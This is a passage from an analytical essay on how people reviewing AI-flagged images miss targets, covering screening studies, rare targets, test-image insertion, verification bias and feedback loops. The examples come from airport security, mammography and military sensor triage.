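A box in the wrong place can be as much of a problem as no box. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners and analyzed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to check each X-ray image for bombs, guns and knives, while simulated software drew red boxes around possible explosives. The software's only errors were false alarms on harmless bags for one group, miscues for a second, and both for a third. A miscue was a box around something harmless in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere.

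Screeners who got miscues missed about eight percentage points more of the knives. In the group whose only cues were miscues, half of the knife images had a miscue. If all the extra misses came from those images, the effect on them was about twice as large. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear.

The screeners recognized most of the miscues as wrong, so they were not following the software blindly. Huegli and colleagues suggest that they may have decided the red frame was nothing and stopped searching. An analyst who correctly rejects a box around a haystack could miss a launcher in the same way, and the unit's records would show a correct rejection.

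The same experiment had better results for bombs. The software marked only 75 percent of them, but the screeners found between 90 and 93 percent, depending on the group. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must also have found at least 60 percent of the unmarked ones. These screeners had trained specifically on bombs, knew how often the software missed them, and rated their trust in it at only about 3 out of 7. Omission errors are evidently not inevitable, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it is unclear whether the screeners would have found even more bombs without the software.

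### Better on average

Cues usually improve average performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from patients with cancer, both with and without AI. With AI, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and reading time barely changed. Sensitivity rose from 82 to 87 percent, though that difference could be chance.

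With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1 percent, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the cancer instead of 4.4. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI is usually right. But people who spend less time on unmarked tissue will also spend less time on a cancer that the AI has missed. The two mammography studies are therefore consistent, because an analyst's average performance can improve even as the analyst becomes more likely to miss the targets that the software misses.

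### Looking first without the boxes

One remedy is to hide the detector's boxes until the analyst has searched the image. In the earlier example, an analyst who finds 80 percent of targets and a detector that finds 60 percent together found 92 percent, but only if the analyst searched as if the software were not there. Suppose instead that the boxes are visible from the start and that the analyst's sensitivity to unmarked targets falls from 80 percent to 44 percent, the same proportional drop as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The table assumes that the analyst accepts every correct box.

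| How the analyst works | Targets found if software flags 60% | Targets found if software flags 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 80% | 80% |
| With boxes from the start | 78% | 94% |
| Alone first, then with boxes | 92% | 98% |

With the weaker detector, an analyst using the boxes does slightly worse than one with no software. With the stronger detector, the boxes help a great deal, even if the analyst relies on them too much. The results were similar in Skitka's experiment, where students gained about 13 percentage points on events the aid announced correctly and lost about 38 on events it missed. The gains and losses would cancel out if the aid missed one event in four, though people would probably trust such a poor aid less, which would reduce the effect.

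Looking first takes time, and people may cling to their first answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested something close to this in *What is Human in Judgment?* They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public in 9.0 percent, apparently counting all trials with AI advice. For trials where the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8 and 18 percent.

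Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. They see this as a sign of algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of automated advice, but the figure is weak evidence of it. Only about half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45 percent of trials would mean ignoring nine in ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the advice. Distrust is still possible, as operators showed when they gave up on early Maven models.

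### Warnings, training and blame

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to prevent errors. The students with the flight monitor made them despite the warning, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays after being told the system was unreliable. The cadets did respond to information about testing. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public responded almost identically in both cases.

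Showing the software's uncertainty about each object might work better, for instance by drawing a faint outline around the launcher that scored 0.48. The experiments that marked every possible target suggest that an outline would at least get the analyst to look at it. But more marks also take more time. According to AuntMinnie, the mammogram readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. An outline also can't help with an object that the software has treated as background, because there is no score to show.

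The cadets' better results may be partly due to their military training and their courses on AI. But the cadets were also better than the public at the practice task, though the statistical model allows for this, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The experiment measured only commission errors, because only participants who had received advice could revise their answers. It therefore provides little evidence of what cadets would do if the software marked nothing.

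Experience only partly protects people from a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80 percent when the suggestion was correct to 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82 to 46 percent.

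Holding analysts accountable could backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A commander is therefore more likely to reprimand an analyst for confirming a false alarm than for overlooking an unmarked launcher, even if someone later discovers the launcher. Analysts who expect this would have good reason to check the algorithm's boxes carefully, but little extra reason to search the rest of the image.

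Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports send every bag with an alarm to a second search, so that the first screener can look for other weapons instead of deciding whether the alarm is right. A military unit could similarly have one analyst check the boxes while another searches the same image without them. That would roughly double the work for each image, so a short-staffed unit would probably have to do this only where it most expects to find launchers.

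## Rare targets and synthetic test images

An analyst who searches without boxes still has to look through many images that contain no target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, from 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

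### Radiologists and airport officers

Experts doing their normal jobs seem to have the same problem. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3 percent to 1 percent. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

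The two readings differed in prevalence, but the radiologists also knew that the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. That is plausible, but people who know they are being tested may also try harder.

Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar test in which airport officers searched five sets of baggage images. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

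### Why people miss rare targets

The leading explanation is that people demand more evidence before they call something a target. In signal detection theory, they raise their threshold while d′, their ability to tell targets from everything else, stays the same. Suppose the two hill-shaped curves are two standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, people miss 16 percent of targets and give false alarms on 16 percent of empty images. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation increases misses to 31 percent and cuts false alarms to 7 percent.

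*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 on a standardized scale where 0.8 usually counts as a large effect. d′ changed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The true threshold shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

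Feedback made the shift larger, by 0.97 on the same scale, in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. People who keep learning that they were right to report no target soon stop expecting one. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies overstate the effect for jobs with little immediate feedback, which probably include most image analysis. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shift the other way and start to count more doubtful objects as targets. But radiologists also get little immediate feedback, and they still missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic as in the experiment.

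Some shift makes sense because the rarer launchers are, the less likely a given blur is to be one, and balancing misses against false alarms then requires stronger evidence. Evans and colleagues give the example of a flying saucer, which a sensible observer would be slow to report. The shift does harm when a miss is far worse than a false alarm and people don't allow for that.

A second explanation is that people give up too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that people inspect less of an image before deciding it is empty when targets are rare, but that showing them which parts they had not yet looked at did not help. Early quitting is also a poor explanation for video, because someone watching a continuous feed does not finish one image and move on to the next. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for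 the low prevalence effect* (2024) proposes instead that a rare kind of target has to stand out more before it attracts attention.

Sometimes people see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 20 volunteers looked for tools, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of images with a target | Misses, no correction | Misses, with correction |
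|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

These volunteers averaged less than three seconds per image, so slips were likely. Slips should matter less to a radiologist who spends a minute on a scan, and in harder searches the chance to correct an answer did not remove the effect, according to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. An undo button would still be an easy precaution for an analyst who clears hundreds of flags a shift.

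If the software has drawn a box around a possible launcher, quitting the search early matters less, because the analyst knows where to look. But the analyst still has a higher threshold for calling something a target and a habit of pressing "reject".

### Prevalence after the filter

By discarding mostly empty images, sensor triage makes targets more common in what people see. Let p be the prevalence before the filter, s the filter's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. Then:

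prevalence after the filter = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The prevalence of targets among the tiles that pass the filter equals the filter's precision. In the example with a million tiles, the strict threshold raises prevalence from 0.01 percent to 3.1 percent, while the low threshold raises it to only 0.9 percent.

The filter multiplies the odds that an item contains a target by s/f, which is about 316 at the strict threshold (0.60/0.0019) and 90 at the low one (0.90/0.01). In mammography the gain can be much smaller. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. If software removed half of all mammograms without losing any cancers, it would only double the odds, and prevalence would rise from about 0.4 percent to 0.8 percent. Radiologists would have half as much work but would hardly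 notice the higher prevalence.

The rise from 0.01 to 3 percent could make a real difference to detection. In the smartphone game *Airport Scanner*, players search baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

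If analysts behaved like these players, filtering would help them find more targets even at an agency with unlimited staff. Analysts who looked at all million tiles would find about 27 of the 100 targets. Analysts who saw only the flags would find about 55 (0.60 × 92), even though the filter had already discarded 40 of the targets. The comparison is rough, because the game's percentages are for particular kinds of item and some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognize, but it is still a good argument for filtering.

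However, a prevalence of 3 percent is still low. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analyzed had a prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and those experiments found the effect. An analyst reviewing 1,960 flags would reject about 32 for every real one. For half of the flags to be real, s/f would have to be about 10,000, which at a sensitivity of 60 percent allows only 60 false alarms per million tiles.

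The empty tiles that the software wrongly flags are the ones that look most like targets. Analysts find it harder to tell a launcher from a haystack that resembles one than from a bare field, so they lose some of the benefit of higher target prevalence.

One type of target can also stay extremely rare. If 59 of the 60 real flags are trucks and one is a launcher, launchers make up 0.05 percent of the queue, well within the range where the game's players missed most items. A filter therefore helps most when it discards nearly all the empty images, loses few targets, and passes on each important type of target often enough for analysts to expect it.

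### Fictional threats at airports

Airports add fake threats to X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often. In this method, called threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-rays of about 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to flag a possible threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the X-ray again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

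The software records the share of fictional threats that each screener finds. Screeners in the European Union who score too low must take extra training. The method is also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect and to keep screeners motivated, since they would otherwise almost never find anything.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analyzed 1,199,838 insertions of fictional threats seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system put these threats in 2.9 percent of bags, close to the share of real targets in the filtered tile example.

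They first examined reliability, the proportion of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. A score based on about 100 insertions reached 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Reliability rises with the number of insertions:

new reliability = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new number of insertions divided by the old number. In the first six months, 93 insertions gave a reliability of 0.7, and 159 gave 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend if a low score has consequences for the screener. By the last six months, it took 189 insertions to reach 0.7 and 324 to reach 0.8, and four in five screeners had seen fewer than 324. Scores had risen so much that there was little difference between screeners left to measure. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned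 to recognize the stored images.

The researchers then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50 percent better odds of finding a real one, which would raise a detection rate of 79 percent to about 85 percent. The scores are useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find, because the screeners did better on the fictional ones. The data also had no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener could have scored well just by pressing the button more often.

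Some synthetic test images are visibly fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About 34 percent of the images had visible artifacts or an unrealistic scene. A weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe, float at an odd angle, or lie implausibly on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8 percent of the images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may learn to look for artifacts instead of weapons.

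### Do extra targets improve the search?

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing searchers' responses and adding a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

Chen and Howe tested a more sustained version for breast screening. Their volunteers, who were not radiologists, looked for faint shapes present in 4 percent of images. The researchers then added enough extra images with targets, called catch trials, to raise prevalence to 44 percent. Compared with having two people read every image, the catch trials increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in d′. The researchers had hoped to proceed to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

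*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reported better results with a similar method. Students searched for a letter among similar shapes, and the researchers scattered probes, which were extra images with a known target, through the task. In the experiment with eye-tracking, probes raised the share of real targets found from 68 to 76 percent, with no significant change in false alarms. Students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter most common in the probes, but they did not inspect more shapes. A later experiment suggested that probes worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

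The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When the probes contained only one of the letters, the students' detection of the other did not improve.

The two studies may disagree because they made different parts of the task difficult. Becker and colleagues used letters that were easy to recognize once seen, so looking in the right place helped. Chen and Howe used faint shapes that were hard to judge even up close. An analyst who checks boxes does something more like Chen and Howe's task, so inserted targets would probably lead the analyst to confirm more real launchers but also to mistake more haystacks for launchers. An analyst who searches whole images might get more of the benefit that Becker and colleagues found.

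### Fake launchers in a live feed

None of these experiments with inserted targets took place in an armed force, and it is unclear whether any force inserts fake targets into live feeds. A force that does would have good reason to keep it secret, since an enemy could use the results to learn how many targets its analysts miss.

The cost could be modest. If the unit in the tile example added 60 fake targets to its 1,960 daily flags, prevalence would double to about 6 percent, at a cost of about one hour of one analyst's time. Each of the four analysts would see 15 fakes a day and reach 100 in seven working days. Matching the 44 percent prevalence in Chen and Howe's experiment would take more than 1,400 fakes a day, which would occupy three of the four analysts full time. Insertion at a reasonable rate is therefore better suited to measuring analysts' performance than to curing the low-prevalence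 effect. (Fakes inserted before the filter would test the software instead.)

Realistic test images would be harder to make than at an airport. A fake launcher needs the right shadow, blur and viewing angle, and perhaps tracks leading to it. It also has to be somewhere an enemy would plausibly hide one. An analyst who checks another sensor or the next satellite pass will find nothing there. The unit could instead insert complete old images of real launchers, which would look more realistic, but the season or the landscape might give them away.

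The choice of fakes would also affect what analysts look for. If the library contains only familiar launchers, the experiment with T and O suggests that analysts will get better at finding those but not at finding a new type, much as a classifier is limited to the types in its label set.

The greatest danger is that someone acts on a fake. A fake launcher added to an image of a real field has real coordinates, and a user of the Maven Smart System could order a strike on them. When Evans and colleagues inserted their mammograms, they invented patient names and numbers, blocked the cases from official interpretation, and told radiologists that a case had been inserted as soon as they tried to file an abnormal report on it. A military system would similarly have to remove the fake as soon as an analyst confirmed it, then show the image again in case it contained something real. It would also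 have to keep fakes out of everything else that draws on the same feed, such as an ally's copy, a language model's summary or the training data for the next detector.

The safest course would be to insert fakes only into archived or routine imagery that nobody is using to choose targets. But analysts may work differently on such imagery than during a battle, when they have less time for each flag and a miss does the most harm.

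## Why missed detections produce no feedback

Usually nobody finds out when software discards a real launcher, whereas a unit finds out that an analyst has overlooked a fake one because someone put it there.

Analysts correct false alarms. When an analyst opens a flagged image and sees a haystack, they reject the detection, and developers can use the image to train the next model. Pierson writes that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones, and Allen describes how Maven's first users quickly told its developers when they were on the wrong track. Visible mistakes can also reveal gaps in the training data. Albon reports in *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* that the imagery agency NGA did not usually train its models to recognize destroyed equipment until the war in Ukraine made that relevant. The article doesn't explain how the agency noticed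 the gap, but any analyst can see that labeling a burnt-out wreck "tank" is a mistake.

Maven's first users could probably report some missed detections, because they were watching the video anyway and could see a truck drive past without a box around it. Analysts who open only flagged images can't see what the algorithm missed in the images it didn't flag.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a test. Patients who test positive usually get a biopsy or another definitive check, but most who test negative don't. The error this causes is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients.

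| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. The correction assumes that the patients who weren't biopsied in each group resemble those who were. That gives about 67 cancers among all the patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among all those with normal scans (400 × 5/40). The scan's corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

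This estimate depends heavily on the five cancers in the bottom row. The corrected sensitivity would be 77 percent if the biopsies had found two cancers there, 87 percent if they had found one, and 100 percent if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which a tenth of the patients had the definitive check. After correction, these studies were about as precise as a study of 100 patients who had all been checked. In a real study of a self-test for cervical cancer, the corrected sensitivity was 100 percent, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70 percent.

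Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

A military unit that reviews only flags is worse off than the doctors. In the tile example with the strict threshold, analysts check all 1,960 flags and none of the other 998,040 tiles. The correction requires the share of checked discarded tiles that contain targets, which is undefined here because no discarded tiles were checked. Analysts would find the same 60 targets in the flags whether the region held 60 targets in total (a sensitivity of 100 percent) or 600 (10 percent).

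Checking a few discarded tiles would probably not reveal the missed targets. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 96 percent chance of containing none of the 40, and the corrected sensitivity would then be calculated as 100 percent. An audit would need a much larger sample, or one focused on tiles more likely to contain missed targets.

### Selective labels

Sometimes a person's decision, rather than a test result, determines which outcomes anyone learns. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. Their example in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him. The judge may also have relied on something missing from the records, such as how the defendant behaved in court. This violates the assumption behind Begg and Greenes' correction that only the test result influenced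 who got checked.

Sensor triage has both problems, because the records depend on the analyst's judgment as well as the threshold. If analysts recognize 80 percent of the 60 real targets flagged each day, they record the other 12 as false alarms.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method for comparing people with algorithms uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Military units with different thresholds could similarly learn from each other. In the tile example, a unit with the low threshold flags 90 of the 100 targets, so its records would show that the strict threshold misses 30 of them. Both thresholds miss the other ten targets, so neither unit's records would contain them.

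Standard statistical adjustments for biased samples often fail on this problem, even when the records include everything that influenced the decision, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). One common adjustment gives extra weight to the kinds of cases people seldom check. It can't work with a fixed threshold, because nobody checks any tiles below the threshold.

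The records can even make a better detector look worse. The core difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve. Suppose a new detector finds 55 of the 60 targets that the old one flagged and 35 of the 40 that the old one missed. Its true sensitivity is 90 percent, up from 60. But if the unit tests both detectors on the old confirmed targets, the new one scores 92 percent and the old one scores 100, and the 35 new finds may count as false alarms.

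### When a detector gets worse

Suppose the enemy starts using better netting, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The table compares this with two other situations, assuming that analysts recognize every real target among the flags.

| | Before | Better netting | Half the targets leave | Better netting, twice the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
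| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Total flags | 1,960 | 1,930 | 1,930 | 1,960 |
| Confirmed targets | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Missed targets | 40 | 70 | 20 | 140 |

If the enemy hides its launchers under better netting, the unit gets 30 fewer flags and confirms 30 targets instead of 60. It would get the same numbers if half the launchers had left. A commander who has been bombing launchers for a month could reasonably take the drop as a sign that the strikes are working.

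The last column shows a worse case, in which the enemy brings in another 100 launchers along with the netting. The number of missed targets rises from 40 to 140, but the unit's figures don't change. The unit observes only the number of targets multiplied by the sensitivity, so a rise in one can hide a fall in the other.

The total number of flags is an especially poor warning sign, because a drop of 30 is only 1.5 percent and could easily be chance. In August 2024 Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said "the number of detections are way up" while explaining why the agency needed more computing power (Breaking Defense, 2024). The rise may well reflect real progress, but more images, more models or more false alarms would also raise the count.

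The scores of the confirmed targets may help show whether netting is hiding launchers or the launchers have left. If the netting makes every launcher a little harder to recognize, more of the confirmed ones will score just above the threshold, whereas if half the launchers have left, the rest should score as before. A unit could watch for this shift with little effort, but it would see no shift if the enemy completely hid half the launchers under netting and left the others uncovered.

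### Retraining on the detector's own results

Developers usually retrain the model when an enemy fields new equipment, but the missing feedback can distort the new training data. Suppose that 50 of the 100 launchers stand in the open and 50 under netting, and that the detector flags 45 of those in the open and 15 of those under netting.

If developers retrain the detector only on confirmed flags, a quarter of the new launcher images will show netting, although half of real launchers have it. A type of launcher that the detector never flags will not appear in the new images. Retraining then mostly improves the detector on targets it could already find.

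The developers also need images of empty ground, and the easiest source is the tiles the algorithm discarded. Labeling all 998,040 of these tiles as empty would mislabel only 40 of them, or 0.004 percent, but those 40 include 35 of the 50 launchers under netting. The training data would then label 15 netted launchers as launchers and 35 as empty ground, so the next model could become worse at finding them.

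A branch of machine learning called positive and unlabeled learning avoids this mistake by treating unreviewed items as unknown. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes methods that use a propensity score, the probability that a real positive with certain characteristics gets a label:

e(x) = P(labeled | characteristics x, real positive)

Dividing each count by this propensity score corrects the mix. The 45 launchers in the open have a propensity of 0.9 and the 15 under netting have a propensity of 0.3, so each group counts as 50, the true number. But the propensity here is the detector's sensitivity to each kind of launcher, which the unit doesn't know. For a type the detector never flags, the propensity is zero and there are no examples to reweight.

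### Sending sensors back to the same places

Feedback can also distort sensor coverage. If drones go wherever earlier flags came from, they will produce more flags there, which will seem to justify sending more drones.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyzed this process mathematically for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They imagine an urn with red and black balls, one color for each of two neighborhoods. Every day, they draw a ball at random, send the only officer to the matching neighborhood, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

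If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the officer's time should split evenly in the long run, but it settles at a random split, with odds that depend on the balls the urn started with. If the urn started with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10 and 11 percent, the officer eventually spends all the time in the neighborhood with the 11 percent rate.

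This can take a very long time: if both neighborhoods start with long, equal crime records, the urn would have to grow billions of times larger before the second neighborhood got 90 percent of the patrols. With rates that close, the starting records matter far more in practice than the difference in rates.

The loop ran much faster in a simulation with data from Oakland, California, where the rates differed more and old records gradually expired. Based on estimated drug use, patrols should have been split 57 to 43 percent between the two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents. Within 1,000 simulated days, all the patrols were going to the neighborhood that should have received 57 percent.

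Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the police are. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula implies a final split of about 60 to 40, which is close to correct. But when they simulated PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

One remedy is to discard more records from the places that police visit most. If 90 percent of patrols go to one of two neighborhoods, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct split. An agency could apply the same idea by counting flags per image instead of total flags.

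The analogy with military sensors holds to the extent that past flags determine where the sensors go, but often other things matter too. Satellites routinely photograph large areas, and launchers move, perhaps away from places with many drones overhead. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wants AI to continually suggest options to the people who direct its satellites, based on standing needs, current events and the satellites' limits. Past flags could influence any of these suggestions but would not be the only influence.

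The military problem is harder in another respect. Ensign and colleagues assume that an officer finds crime at its true rate, and they warn that their remedy might fail otherwise. A detector that finds 90 percent of launchers in the open but 30 percent of those under netting violates this assumption. If a desert has as many launchers in the open as a forest has under netting, the desert will produce three times as many correct flags per image. Even with the remedy, three-quarters of the drones would go to the desert.

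In April 2023, Sean Kirkpatrick, director of the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates sightings of unidentified objects, showed senators a map of reported sightings. He said the map had a heavy "collection bias" because the reports came from where the military has its sensors and training ranges. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Mission, Activities, Oversight, and Budget* (2023) also records his plan for extra collection in areas on the map with a lot of activity. This is a sensible way to learn more about known sightings, but it will reveal little about areas with few reports.

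### Feedback from outside the filter

Analysts learn of some missed targets later, for example when a hidden launcher fires, another sensor picks it up, or someone on the ground reports it. They can then go back to stored footage. Allen describes how analysts rewound drone video after a roadside bomb in Iraq to see who had planted it and where they had come from.

The best-documented military case involves radar. In early 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon up to 200 feet tall crossed North America before an American fighter shot it down. General Glen VanHerck, commander of the joint US-Canadian air defense command, NORAD, then admitted that it had not detected four earlier balloons. Intelligence agencies had inferred their presence from other sources and told NORAD afterward, according to the Department of Defense briefing transcript *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace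 Defense Command* (2023).

Air defense radars use "velocity gates", which remove slow objects so that clutter doesn't overwhelm operators. After the balloon, NORAD reviewed its data and adjusted the gates to let through slower and smaller objects. Lieutenant General Alain Pelletier of NORAD told Canada's parliament that this change risked more false contacts from birds or even dust, but had probably allowed NORAD to detect the objects that followed, according to openparliament.ca.

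Fighters shot down three of those objects in three days. The Pentagon did not consider any of them a military threat and could not yet identify them, according to a second transcript, the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). Relaxing the filter had revealed objects that NORAD would probably have missed before, but nobody knew how many of them were worth shooting down.

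Feedback on some of the balloons came years late, and only because other agencies had independent sources. It is also unclear how much the gates contributed to the misses. VanHerck would not explain in public why NORAD had missed the earlier balloons, and he said operators were now on heightened alert, which could account for some of the new detections.

Tracing a missed launcher to a particular filter would be difficult, because any stage from collection to human review could have missed it. To identify the stage, investigators need the original image, the detector's score, the threshold in use that day and a record of what the analyst opened. If the system stored only the flags, they can't reconstruct what happened.

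Attacks are also a misleading sample of what the software missed. If two of the 40 missed launchers fire, the unit knows of 60 that it found and two that it didn't, which suggests a sensitivity of 97 percent. Looking only at launchers that fire creates the opposite error. An army that destroys most of the launchers it finds will come under fire mainly from the ones it missed, so the detector will seem worse than it is. (Breast screening has a form of delayed feedback too, in the cancers that appear between one screening and the next.)

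Kirkpatrick's office was trying to get such feedback without waiting for an attack. It obtained unfiltered radar data and compared them with pilots' accounts to find radar patterns that would let software recognize such objects automatically. Kirkpatrick told the senators that people had spotted some of the objects outside the filters' range, but that keeping people watching all the time would cost too much.

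## AI triage of medical images

Breast screening offers the best tests so far of people who review what software has selected, partly because screening programs eventually learn about many of the tumors they miss, which usually grow until a woman or her doctor notices them. European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97 percent are normal, according to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. The figure comes from Vara, a company that sells such software. Radiologists are scarce, so hospitals have much the same reason as armies to run software over the images first.

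Two large trials that used Transpara, the system in the UCLA study, reported results in 2026. Transpara gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. In the Swedish trial, one radiologist instead of two read the exams with low scores, and in the Spanish trial nobody read them.

### One reader instead of two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, covered 105,915 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its main results. It worked like this:

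1. The researchers assigned each woman at random to screening with or without AI.
2. In the AI group, exams that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and exams that scored 10 went to two, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.
3. In the other group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.
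4. The researchers then counted interval cancers in both groups. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

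The radiologists in the AI group also did 44 percent less reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

MASAI was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin for interval cancers was 20 percent. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI therefore narrowly passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it "cuts interval cancers by 12%", as AusDoc wrote in its headline.

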